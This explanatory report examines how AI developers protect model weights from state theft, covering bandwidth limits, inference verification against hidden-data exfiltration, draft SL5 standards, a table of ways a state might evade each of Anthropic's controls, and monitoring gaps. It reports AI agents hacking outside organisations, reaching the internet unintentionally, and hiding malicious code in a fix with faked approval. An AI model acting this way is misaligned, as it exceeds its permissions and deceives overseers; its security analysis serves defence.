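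Developers can protect weights by limiting how fast data can leave, even if they never detect the intruder. The limit works best in hardware, where someone who has taken over the software can't raise it. It also has to apply to the combined output of all the machines that hold the weights, because ten thousand servers limited to one megabit per second each could together send out a terabyte in about 13 minutes.

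Compression weakens this defence. Research published in 2026 found that thieves can compress weights much further than a company serving customers would, because thieves don't need to unpack the file quickly. If compression made the file ten times smaller, the 93 days would shrink to about nine.

How well a limit works also depends on how much the model legitimately has to send. To make a one-terabyte theft take a year, the limit would have to be about 250 kilobits per second, enough for roughly 8,000 tokens of English text per second. That might do for a company's own research but not for a service with hundreds of millions of users. RAND's interviewees disagreed about output limits, though they may well have been picturing different services. Some called the limits extremely useful and nearly painless, while others thought they would seriously harm legitimate use and not work.

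### Checking the answers for hidden data

If a service sends out about a terabyte of answers a day, a thief who controlled its servers could in principle smuggle out a one-terabyte model in that traffic in about a day. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to make this much slower.

A language model writes an answer by calculating a probability for every possible next token and then picking one with the help of a random number. A compromised server could instead choose between equally natural words to encode stolen data. The thief could decode the data, but the answer would look normal to everyone else, so filters that look for strange text are easy to fool.

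The proposed defence removes most of this freedom. The random numbers come from a fixed starting value, called a seed, so a server that is working correctly can produce very few different tokens at each step. A separate, isolated server receives the request and the finished answer, and works out which tokens the model should have produced. Checking the answer takes less computation than generating it, because the checking server can process all the tokens at once.

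Honest servers don't always agree, though, because small differences in how chips round numbers can change which token comes out, even with the same seed. The researchers therefore estimated how likely each mismatch is to be innocent. They tested the method on four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion weights. On the largest model, less than 0.5% of the traffic could still carry hidden data, with a false-alarm rate below 1%, so a theft that would have taken one day would take more than 200 days.

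The stolen model might be out of date by then, but it could still do whatever it could do when it was new. A thief who compressed the file to a tenth of its size would need only about 20 days.

The method also requires a trustworthy checking server, since an attacker who controlled both servers could approve the leak. The compromised server must not be able to choose the seed, or it could hide data in that choice. Rinberg and colleagues also exclude cases where the model reveals its own weights as part of its intended behaviour. The check covers only a model's answers, so it can't stop someone from copying a backup, bribing an engineer or breaking into the cluster where the developer trains the next model. The researchers present it mainly as a way to get from SL3 to SL4, and as a basis for SL5.

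### A draft standard for SL5

RAND's levels are benchmarks, and RAND says they are not a complete standard. The SL5 Task Force has started to write one. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) is a preliminary version, numbered 0.1. Security leaders from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, though that doesn't mean they endorse all of it. The task force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to put it in place within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips.

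The draft puts development, training and internal use on a network with no outside connection. Every machine on that network that directly handles the weights belongs to a "weight enclave" inside a single building. Only tested, digitally signed code can run there, and nobody can write and run code on the spot. Hardware limits how much data can leave, and people have to carry larger transfers by hand on encrypted storage devices.

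Under the draft, AI agents that do research can write and run their own experiments, but only in confined environments outside the weight enclaves. This keeps the company's least predictable code away from the weights, its most valuable file.

The physical rules resemble those for buildings that hold top-secret intelligence. They require shielding against radio leaks, entrances with two interlocking doors, and a ban on wireless devices. Only staff with the highest of five internal clearances can enter without an escort, and two of them must be there at all times. The chips must protect the weights even if an attacker takes over the computer around them or tampers with the hardware.

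Thiergart and colleagues are open about what they haven't solved:

- They have not set the actual bandwidth limits, which depend on the size of the model.
- They don't know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help.
- No reliable way exists to detect outside data that an attacker has designed to corrupt a model, so the draft requires developers to screen it and to invest in better methods.
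- Suitable chips may not arrive in time. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, some protections still depend on a separate processor, and commercial security designs generally don't cover physical attacks.
- This version has no specific measures against an AI model that tries to steal its own weights, although many of the defences against states would help.

Other standards are also at an early stage. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a survey of threats and gaps, was still an initial public draft in July.

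The draft's limits could slow developers a lot. Developers now spread some training across distant sites, which have to exchange huge amounts of data, and the limits may make this impossible. The draft offers a speculative alternative, in which sites doing reinforcement learning would exchange their updates once a day on physical storage devices. Engineers would also have to wait for tests and signatures before running new code near the weights.

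Lost sales could cost even more. The public can't reach any part of the isolated network, so a company couldn't sell access to a model it kept there. The draft is mainly intended for a developer close to automating AI research, who might gain more from using a model as a researcher than from selling access to it. That is plausible, but it would be hard to persuade a company that depends on subscriptions to isolate its model.

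In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the Washington think tank IFP, Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. He proposes that the US government own them and run them in partnership with companies. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* adds that security is simpler and cheaper to include from the start than to add later, and sometimes can't be added later. This matters because companies are now building data centres at record speed, and IAPS judges that they are not on track to resist advanced states.

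### Is state-proof security possible?

Some of RAND's interviewees thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

Those who doubt that a state can be stopped have a strong case. A billion-dollar operation can try many methods for years, and it needs only one to work. An isolated network still takes in new chips, software and staff, any of which can give the attacker access. The defender also has to follow its own rules every day, under constant pressure to make exceptions. A company that finds full isolation too expensive may well choose weaker protection and claim that it is equivalent.

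Thiergart is more hopeful, but sees no easy way to reach SL5. In the 2025 talk she called it a huge infrastructure project that would need industry and government to work together, and asked whether developers could run models for users at all at that level. She also thinks copying the government's methods wouldn't work, because security clearances take too long, strict separation of teams would slow research too much, and top engineers won't move to the desert. The 2026 draft addresses the last point by allowing secure offices in cities such as San Francisco.

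According to the Institute for Security and Technology's draft *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, on the current path SL5 will probably also come too late for the automation of AI research, when developers will need it most.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) makes the most optimistic claim, arguing that developers can build SL5 data centres today with proven technology. The design splits the system into separate parts and connects them with data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. It also relies on mathematical proofs that critical components work as intended. Such a facility would have limited connections, fixed software and very few visitors, so RAND recommends it only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

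RAND's design gives up full use, so it is compatible with Nevo's claim that no existing facility or plan could both fully use frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. The design protects a finished model that serves a limited group through narrow channels. It exists only on paper, and RAND's next step is detailed design and prototypes. It makes SL5 look achievable for that limited use, but nobody has yet shown how to achieve it for a public service with hundreds of millions of users, or for a cluster where researchers change the code every day.

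An agent's weights pass through such a cluster before the model is finished. Nevo suggests that small secure facilities could also serve as emergency shelters for models found after training to need the highest protection. That would work only if nobody had already copied the weights.

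## Can today's AI developers keep out a state attacker?

Today's AI developers probably can't keep out a state that makes a serious effort. Outside assessors, former US security officials and Anthropic itself all describe defences that could stop criminals but not the most capable governments. They disagree mainly about how far short the companies fall.

### The December 2026 ratings

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported on security assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3), according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). SL3 is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders, and only SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop states.

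Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the US National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, told the newspaper that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". She said people in her field had been warning about this for years. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, saw a mismatch between what the companies say about the risks of AI and what they spend on cybersecurity.

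Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. That is a fair objection to the precision of the ratings. An outsider can learn much from published policies, interviews and past incidents, but can't test whether a bandwidth limit works or count the engineers who can copy a file. An outside rating could therefore be too harsh if the assessors missed a defence that the company keeps quiet about, or too generous if they gave credit for a rule that staff routinely ignore.

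The ratings come from two unnamed assessors, and Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report. This evidence is probably too weak to distinguish "at SL3" from "just below SL3". The difference between SL3 and SL4 matters much more for theft by a state, and there Anthropic's own account supports the assessors' ratings.

### Which attackers Anthropic plans for

Anthropic describes its weight security in an appendix to its August 2026 risk report. According to ai.rud.is, the company designed its ASL-3 protections to stop cybercriminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. (ASL-3 is Anthropic's own standard, sometimes confused with SL3 because the names happen to be similar.) Sophisticated insiders and states that use new chains of zero-days are explicitly out of scope. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, and a chain uses several in turn to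 get past successive defences.

Anthropic says that no frontier developer, including Anthropic itself, currently meets the higher bar. According to Faisal, the company says it is investing heavily to meet it.

Anthropic's standard excludes sophisticated insiders, which gives some support to Rosen's "not even fully". RAND's SL3 is supposed to handle insiders as well as gangs, so Anthropic's standard looks slightly weaker. How much weaker depends on what Anthropic counts as sophisticated.

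The exclusion for states covers more attackers than it seems to. RAND's experts thought even routine state operations would usually succeed in using such flaws against basic security, and a state that had none would be poorly equipped. Anthropic's defences may well stop an agency that relies on stolen passwords and known flaws, but people are worried about better-equipped agencies.

Protection also varies between models. In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed controls against weight theft among the ASL-3 protections, which covered Claude Opus 4.6. The older Claude Sonnet 4 had only the less extensive ASL-2 protections. Guarding the most dangerous models most closely makes sense, but Anthropic drew this distinction in a discussion of chemical and biological weapons, and a model that is little help with such weapons could still be a very good agent.

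### How the ten controls work

Anthropic names ten controls in the August appendix. The table adds general ways a well-equipped attacker might get around each type of control. These are not known weaknesses at Anthropic.

| Control | What it does | How a state might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing bandwidth | Make it slow to copy a very large file | Compress the file and take it over weeks or months |
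| Approval by two people for access to weights | Stops one dishonest or deceived employee from acting alone | Recruit two people, or attack the software that checks for approval |
| Binary allowlisting | Lets only approved programs run | Exploit a flaw in an approved program |
| Hardware security keys | Make a stolen password useless without a physical key | Wait until the user has logged in, then take over the computer |
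| Device authorisation | Accepts only approved computers | Take over an approved computer |
| Restrictions on cloud storage locations | Limit where data can go in the cloud | Send the data out by another route |
| Hourly re-authentication for powerful cloud accounts | Ends a hijacked session quickly | Finish within the hour, or hijack the next session too |
| Network segmentation | Stops an intruder in one part of the network from moving freely to others | Attack the machines that connect the parts |
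| Central monitoring for anomalies | Alerts staff to unusual behaviour | Imitate normal work and go slowly |
| Network source policies | Reject sensitive operations from unapproved locations | Work through a machine in an approved location |

The controls are much stronger together than separately. Suppose an attacker tricks an engineer into revealing a password. The password is useless without the engineer's physical key, so the attacker steals the data that keeps the engineer logged in. The company's systems reject it because it comes from an unknown computer in the wrong place. The attacker now has to control the engineer's own laptop during working hours, using only programs the laptop allows. Even then, a colleague has to approve access to the weights, and the attacker can only copy the file out slowly while the monitoring system checks for unusual activity.

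A criminal gang would probably be stopped at some point. A state could use one unknown flaw to take over the laptop and another to take over the server that holds the weights, so it would never need approval. It could use a third to hide its activity from the logs, then copy the weights slowly. Anthropic leaves this kind of zero-day chain out of scope.

Anthropic's list of ten controls doesn't include isolated storage for the weights or confidential computing, two of RAND's main measures against states, though Anthropic may use measures it hasn't listed. It has also redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six. That is sensible, since a list of gaps would help thieves, but the public has to take the strength of these controls largely on trust.

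### Does Anthropic meet its own standard?

Critics have argued that Anthropic may not even meet its ASL-3 security standard, which covers corporate espionage. Anthropic runs Claude in other companies' data centres, including those of Amazon and Google, which develop AI models of their own. The critics doubt that Anthropic could stop a determined team inside one of these companies from stealing the model's weights, because the team would have physical access to the machines.

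Defenders of the company agree that the standard covers partners' employees who have physical access to the machines but no authority to access the weights. They believe the company's protections against these employees broadly meet the standard.

Part of the disagreement is about what "corporate espionage" means. It could mean a few rogue employees, or a cloud company using all its resources against a customer, which almost no customer could withstand. The rest is about facts that outsiders can't check, such as how carefully Anthropic has vetted its partners' controls.

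The dispute matters for state theft too, because an intelligence service could recruit the same data-centre staff. If someone with a badge could attach a device to the right machine, the service wouldn't need to get past Anthropic's login system.

### Why the problem is getting harder

Anthropic expects the gap to be difficult to close. One reason, according to ai.rud.is's summary of the August appendix, is that the company keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, and each new site that holds weights is another place to break in. If every site had a 2% chance of a breach each year, the yearly chance of at least one breach would be about 10% with five sites and about 33% with twenty. Real sites are not equally secure, and an attacker would look for the weakest.

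AI models are also improving faster than the defences against them. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models and deliberately gave them internet access. In ten runs, the models acted against real targets. In the most serious case, an agent hid malicious code inside a genuine fix for an open-source program, then used a second account it controlled to make the change look approved. The agent had picked the wrong target, so its work was not at an expert level. But RAND lists attacks through someone else's software among its supply-chain methods, and in 2024 the experts thought a lone professional had only a 20% to 40% chance of succeeding with such methods.

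People can also use these models to attack the developers. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes how three researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, used Claude to break into OpenAI in September. Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, notes that this was part of a bug-hunting programme, in which a company invites outsiders to look for flaws. Reaching a company's weights should require getting past further controls. But a team of three is closer in size to RAND's lone professional than to the hundred-person team it assumes for a routine state operation. If a team that small can get in with an AI model's help, RAND's 2024 estimates for weaker attackers are probably out of date.

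Anthropic's remaining reason is that stealing a model's weights becomes more attractive as developers make it harder to misuse the model in other ways, for example through stricter identity checks and defences against distillation. Better deployment limits can therefore raise the chance of theft, although limits on a developer's own agents can lower it, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

The incentive to steal a model is strongest when outsiders can't use it at all. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff make heavy use of the unreleased Model 2 for coding, agentic work and generating data. Zvi's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, but was only slightly ahead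 on a broader index of capability. A rival who wanted Model 2 would have to break in, because it couldn't open an account or apply to a verification programme.

States now have another reason to try, and AI companies are becoming the sort of target that justifies a top-priority operation. On December 2, 2026, according to Faisal, the US National Security Agency warned that leading AI companies had made undisclosed discoveries that pose a significant threat to cryptographic systems. The agency says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of decrypting it later, so an intelligence service that stole such a discovery might be able to read years of stored messages. A mathematical discovery could fit in a few pages, so limits on bandwidth wouldn't slow its theft. The same service might also want the model that made the discovery, in case it could make more.

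### What other developers have disclosed

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of models that companies use internally, rates frontier developers as a group at roughly SL3. This agrees with the December ratings, though both may rely on much of the same public evidence.

The companies' own disclosures are hard to compare. In June 2024, OpenAI described its research infrastructure, saying that sensitive access required approval by several people and that data could leave only for specified internet addresses. These measures resemble those on Anthropic's list, but OpenAI did not rate itself on RAND's scale. xAI, which makes the Grok models, stated in an August 2025 policy that its security was sufficient to stop a motivated non-state attacker. That statement gives outsiders very little to check.

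Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's levels to recommend a level of security for each dangerous capability. The recommended levels are targets, so they aren't evidence of the level the company has reached.

Several leading Chinese developers avoid much of the problem by publishing their weights, so nobody needs to steal Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI or GLM-5.2 from Z.ai. A state could still want these companies' unreleased models or training methods.

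Anthropic has said more about its weaknesses than most companies, so it can look worse than those that have said less. It admits that states are out of scope, but a competitor's silence on the subject is not evidence of better security. Anthropic also says that nobody meets the higher bar, which suggests that its competitors are in a similar position, although it can't have inspected their systems in detail and has an interest in not looking like the only one.

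### The record of break-ins and leaks

The best-known intrusion at a frontier developer happened in 2023, when a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about the company's technology. The New York Times, which revealed the case in July 2024, reported that the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, so the weights appear to have been safe. But engineers' discussions can help a later attacker work out where the weights are and who has access to them.

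The clearest insider case comes from Google, where a software engineer, Linwei Ding, copied confidential files in 2022 and 2023 about the company's AI chips and the software that runs its data centres. He avoided immediate detection by pasting the material into a notes program on his laptop, converting it to PDF files and uploading those to a personal account. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building to make it look as though he was at work. A US jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. The trade secrets were about hardware and software, not model weights.

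Documents are much smaller than weights, so Ding's method wouldn't work for a file of several terabytes. But he used it for about a year inside a company with some of the best security engineers in the world. A patient insider helping a foreign service with a slow transfer might also continue for a while.

According to ai.rud.is, the contractors who used Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks in April 2026 took no weights or customer data. They reached the model through a supplier's data-collection platform, not the system that serves Anthropic's customers. Press reports of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview may well be about this incident rather than a second one.

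In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models for others to download. Days later, Anthropic said that three of its models had hacked outside organisations (Young, 2026, *Anthropic finds three hacks by its AI models after OpenAI disclosure*). These incidents show that an agent can leave the environment its developer intended for it and enter systems it has no permission to use. They were not thefts of OpenAI's or Anthropic's weights, but an agent with the same skills inside a developer's own network would endanger the weights.

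Weights have leaked before, but only after developers had shared them outside the company. In March 2023, someone posted Meta's LLaMA weights on the forum 4chan, about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a compressed version of an older model that Mistral had given to early users. Neither leak required anyone to defeat a leading developer's security, and the companies could not get the copies back.

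Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights as of December 2025, and none of the 2026 incidents described here was a confirmed weight theft.

### Why the lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence

Stealing a model's weights means copying a file, which leaves the original in place and working as before. The developer would learn of the theft only by noticing the intrusion or the transfer, or by finding the copy in use.

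Some developers seem to have taken the absence of copycat models as a sign that their own had not been stolen. The Washington Times (2024) reports a story from Gladstone AI, a consultancy that had assessed AI risks for the US State Department. A security official at an AI company told an employee that Chinese theft was not a concern because no models resembling the company's work had appeared in China. Gladstone's founders were baffled that anyone would expect a spy to show off what they had taken. An intelligence service could use a stolen model for hacking or analysis without ever releasing it.

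A close resemblance between Chinese and American models wouldn't prove theft, just as the lack of one in 2024 didn't rule it out. Chinese models are now only some months behind the best American ones, but their developers could have achieved that through their own research or through distillation.

It's possible to work out roughly how much the silence should reassure anyone. Let t be the chance, before considering the lack of reports, that a state has stolen weights from a leading developer. Let r be the chance that the public would know by now if it had. Then:

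chance of a theft, given no reports = t(1 − r) / [t(1 − r) + (1 − t)]

If t is 20% and r is 90%, the silence lowers the chance of a theft to about 2%. If r is 10%, the silence lowers it only to about 18%.

For a careful state, r is probably low. RAND's interviewees said that most advanced state attacks stay secret. OpenAI knew about the 2023 intrusion for more than a year before a newspaper revealed it. A company that discovered a theft might keep quiet to protect an investigation or its reputation, or because a government asked it to.

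The company might also fail to notice a theft. Zvi points out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during tests, and that Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI led it to review its old records. Separately, feedback contractors used Anthropic's models for eleven months without the classifiers meant to block dangerous biology. ai.rud.is explains that the setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. The lapse involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges, although a later review found no evidence of worrying misuse.

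Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents also has gaps. An AI monitor checks only 0.2% of one category of internal traffic in which models use tools. If it chooses requests at random, it would have about a 63% chance of checking at least one request from an agent that made 500, but only about a 4% chance for an agent that made 20. It would still have to recognise that something was wrong. In early 2026, an outside tester from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

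None of these failures involved the weight storage, which Anthropic presumably watches more closely than a test environment or a contractor's platform. A transfer of several terabytes is also much easier to spot than an odd request from an agent. So the failures don't prove that a thief would go unnoticed, but they make it hard to argue that Anthropic would surely have caught a state that was trying to hide. Anthropic discloses more of its failures than most developers do.

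### What the companies are doing about it

Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are hiring from US intelligence, with OpenAI reportedly recruiting from the CIA. The chief executive of Strider, a firm that tracks state espionage against businesses, says foreign spies now target large technology companies the same way they target countries.

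This kind of experience could help where ordinary security engineers are weakest, against spies and pressure on staff. A former intelligence officer may recognise the pattern when an engineer has a new friend who asks a lot of questions, which a bandwidth limit can't detect. But even after hiring a few such people, a company can't investigate applicants' pasts as thoroughly as an agency that grants security clearances, and it doesn't automatically receive secret warnings about current operations.

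Bug-hunting programmes can also help by finding flaws before attackers do. Hacktron's researchers reached OpenAI's systems, hopefully before anyone hostile used the same route. These programmes are cheap and work best on flaws that an outsider can find from the internet. They do much less against bribery, tampered chips or an agency that has kept a zero-day secret for years.

These measures are worth having, but they don't meet SL4. According to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), Rosen thinks the companies need to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control of their supply chains and restrict what employees can access. Each of these changes could slow the development of new models.

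A company that accepted these delays on its own could fall behind a competitor that didn't, even if both would prefer to be secure. This is probably the best argument for Neuberger's view that AI companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more", since a rule would impose the delays on every company it covered. Rosen also wants the US government to share classified threat assessments and specialist expertise with the companies. This would help because even a well-funded developer can't easily design defences against methods that only intelligence agencies know about.

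## What does a thief gain if the stolen model is already trained as an agent?

Suppose an intelligence service breaks into a developer's systems and finds two models. Both learned from the same books, code and scientific papers and answer questions about them equally well, but the developer trained only one of them as an agent.

With the agent-trained model, the service can set a goal in the evening, such as getting into a ministry's email, and read the results in the morning. The model without agent training can explain a flaw in a mail server and draft an attack, but a person has to run the attack, give the model any error messages and notice when the whole approach has failed. So by withholding agent training, a developer denies the thief a substitute for skilled staff, at least until the thief adds the training.

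### How much a scaffold adds without agent training

A thief can put the adviser in a scaffold with almost no effort. Bau Lab (2026), a research group, ran six agents on OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that lets agents act without a person approving each step.

A scaffold can help a model a lot and still leave it failing at most tasks. In 2024, researchers at Princeton tested OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in open-source software. Given some relevant files and a single attempt, the model fixed 1.3% of the faults. It fixed 12.5% when they ran it in a scaffold called SWE-agent, which let it open files, edit them and run tests.

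OpenAI's later models come closest to a real comparison of the two thefts. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the base model of GPT-4o, and for 18 months its gains came from post-training and more reinforcement learning. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that GPT-4o solved 31% of a checked subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks and GPT-5 solved 75%.

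Agent training explains only part of that difference, because OpenAI also trained the later models to reason at length before answering. But GPT-4o had already learned to use tools, so a model with no agent training might have scored lower. The comparison still suggests that a thief who took only the older model would have missed more than half of what the same base model could do.

### What it costs to add the training

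Developers have quickly increased the share of computing they spend on reinforcement learning. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that turning its V3 base model into the reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, cost $294,000. That was about 5% of the $5.6 million it reported for training V3. R1's additional training was mostly for mathematics, code and similar problems. For V3.2, in December 2025, DeepSeek trained on agent tasks in more than 1,800 practice environments, and post-training used over 10% as much computing as pre-training. If pre-training cost about as much as V3's, the post-training cost somewhat more than half a million dollars.

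Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has gone much further. It disclosed that it used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pre-training the base model, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article on a marketing firm's site. That may partly be because the base model took little compute to pre-train, so it doesn't show that every frontier developer now uses most of its training compute on reinforcement learning.

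Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning's share of the training budget should be higher for expensive models. In experiments on small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that extra pre-training was the better use of a small budget, but that the best share for reinforcement learning grew with the budget. In one family of models with only 20 million weights, more pre-training also raised the level of performance that reinforcement learning could eventually reach. If that holds for large models, a stolen frontier model without agent training would be an unusually good starting point for a thief's own training.

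Reinforcement learning takes a larger share of a developer's computing budget than of its calculations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, assumes that chips achieve 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pre-training but only 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning, because they spend much of their time generating attempts. At the midpoints of those ranges, each calculation costs twice as much in reinforcement learning as in pre-training. A developer that devotes 10% of its calculations to reinforcement learning would therefore spend about 18% of its computing budget on it.

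Suppose that training a frontier model costs $300 million and that renting a chip costs $2 an hour, the price DeepSeek used. The table shows how long a thief would take to repeat the agent training, with three guesses about that training's share of the cost.

| Agent training as a share of $300 million | With 32 chips | With 1,000 chips | With 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% ($3 million) | 5 years | 2 months | 6 days |
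| 10% ($30 million) | 53 years | 21 months | 2 months |
| 50% ($150 million) | 270 years | 9 years | 10 months |

The table leaves out staff, failed runs and practice environments. These environments can be expensive, since each one needs realistic software, a supply of tasks and an automatic check that the model can't easily cheat. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. But a thief who only wants a model that can hack doesn't need environments for accountancy or genomics, and hacking is fairly easy to check automatically, because the check only has to detect whether the model got into the practice system.

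Small-scale agent training is already routine. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) describes training every weight in models with 4 and 9 billion weights on a single eight-chip server, in 80 to 120 updates. The developer had already post-trained these models, so the experiment shows that improving a small agent takes little compute. It is weaker evidence about the compute needed to make a frontier agent from a model that has had no post-training.

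The cost of training a stolen adviser model to act as an agent will probably fall, too. In a separate article, Epoch AI argues that the cost of reaching a given level of ability drops rapidly and that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3, although the data are thin. A thief could therefore keep the model and train it next year for less.

### Is agency cheap or expensive to add?

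Leaving out agent training does little to delay a thief who can add it cheaply. But if that training is expensive, a developer who does it and then loses the weights has given the thief a far more valuable model.

The evidence suggests that agent training would be cheap for a state. Even $150 million is well within the $1 billion that RAND allows for a top-priority operation, and a large state can find 10,000 chips. The state would also need engineers who have run reinforcement learning at this scale, which is difficult and often fails for obscure reasons. China has such engineers, as DeepSeek's models show. A smaller state might have to hire them, which could delay it by a year or more.

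A delay of two to ten months still has some value, because developers can use it to fix software flaws that the newest models have found, and the stolen model becomes more outdated in the meantime. But developers shouldn't expect withholding to stop a capable state from eventually getting the agent.

A criminal group is in a very different position. With 32 rented chips, it couldn't repeat even the cheapest training in the table, which costs three times RAND's $1 million limit for a gang. It could train a narrow skill or improve a smaller model, but for a general agent at the frontier it would need somebody else to have paid for the training. An agent-trained file would therefore change a gang's abilities much more than an adviser would. Gangs are less likely to break into a frontier developer in the first place, so this matters most if a state's stolen copy leaks or somebody sells it. (A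 gang may also settle for a published open-weight agent.)

The answer to the dilemma therefore depends on the kind of thief. The better a developer's security is against gangs, the more the case for withholding agency depends on how much it hinders states, and it delays them by a few months.

### Would a model designed not to be an agent help?

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. This is the most developed proposal for withholding agency, and it goes further than skipping a stage of training. Yoshua Bengio now leads LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build the system.

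The design has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit the data well. An inference machine then averages over the theories to estimate the probability that a statement is true. For example, it might output 70% for the claim that a drug will lower blood pressure. It keeps no memory between questions.

Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, the ability to act (which they call affordances) and goal-directedness. Scientist AI would have the intelligence, but it could act only by reporting probabilities, and its training would give it no goals. A later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), is more precise about how to avoid creating goals. Training may reward the system for explaining a fixed set of data, but never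 for what happens in the world after it answers. That excludes ordinary agent training, which rewards a model for completing tasks.

Someone could still turn the finished system into an agent, and the 2025 paper explains how. The operator repeatedly asks what an agent would do to achieve some goal, uses a scaffold to carry out the answer, and adds the result to the next question. In its simplest form, the scaffold considers several possible actions and picks one like this:

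next action = the action a with the highest P(goal achieved | everything seen so far, and a)

Suppose the goal is to get into a company's network. The scaffold lists 20 possible next steps, has the predictor estimate the chance of eventual success after each one, takes the best step and gives the predictor the result. A 500-step task would need 10,000 estimates. An agent-trained model would usually just write the next command, so the predictor could be many times slower on the same chips. But a thief could save the predictor's best choices and train the model to produce them directly, or apply ordinary agent training to the stolen weights.

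The Scientist AI paper proposes guardrails against these risks. A second copy of Scientist AI would estimate the probability that an answer leads to harm, and the system would withhold the answer if that probability was too high. The paper also calls for security around the system, laws and international treaties, because technical measures can't deal with these risks alone. It considers conversion dangerous enough that humanity might one day need a safe superintelligent agent to defend itself against a converted one.

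Guardrails of this kind could work well for the developer, but a thief who has the weights wouldn't run the second copy that serves as the guardrail. The safety argument in the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues covers harm that comes from the predictor itself. It explicitly leaves out deliberate misuse by people and the safety of agents that others build on top of the predictor.

Bengio has since made conversion part of his plan. In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice, he accepted that an honest predictor can supply an agent's decisions if someone asks it about actions and goals. He wants to build such an agent himself while keeping the safety guarantees. The same network would answer questions about which action to take and about harm, and its training would stop the agent from exploiting the guardrail's mistakes. However, a thief could ask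 only about which action to take. Bengio himself said that somebody who wanted AI to replace humanity "could just remove the guardrail".

Critics of the original proposal think it distinguishes too sharply between agents and other systems. A program that only grades chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as someone plays its highest-graded move. Some also doubt that a system can learn much about cause and effect without acting and seeing what happens. Defenders reply that it still matters whether training selected the system for its effects on the world, because a system without such training is less likely to start pursuing hidden goals of its own. That is a good reply to concerns about accidents, but it doesn't help much with theft, because a thief supplies the goals.

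Other objections are practical. Wiblin, who conducted the interview, notes critics' concern that Scientist AI may arrive too late, because frontier models improve quickly and are expensive to match. LawZero has raised about $35 million, while a frontier-scale version would need billions. Until someone builds that version, nobody can measure how capable an agent a thief could make from it, or how long the conversion would take.

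### How many agents could a thief run?

A stolen model that only gives advice makes a thief's hackers faster, but the thief still needs them. A stolen agent can do much of their work itself. Copying it takes minutes, whereas training a person takes years, so the number of agents a thief can run depends mainly on how many chips the thief has.

As an illustration, suppose a thief has 1,000 accelerators (the specialised chips that run AI models), each producing 1,000 tokens per second, and that each agent uses 50 tokens per second:

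1,000 × 1,000 ÷ 50 = 20,000 agents at once

DeepSeek's figures suggest that the first two inputs are reasonable for some models. In early 2025, the company published one day's statistics for the service that ran V3 and R1. The service used an average of about 227 servers, each with eight chips, and generated 168 billion tokens in 24 hours. That is about 1,070 tokens per second per chip, counting the chips that were processing users' input.

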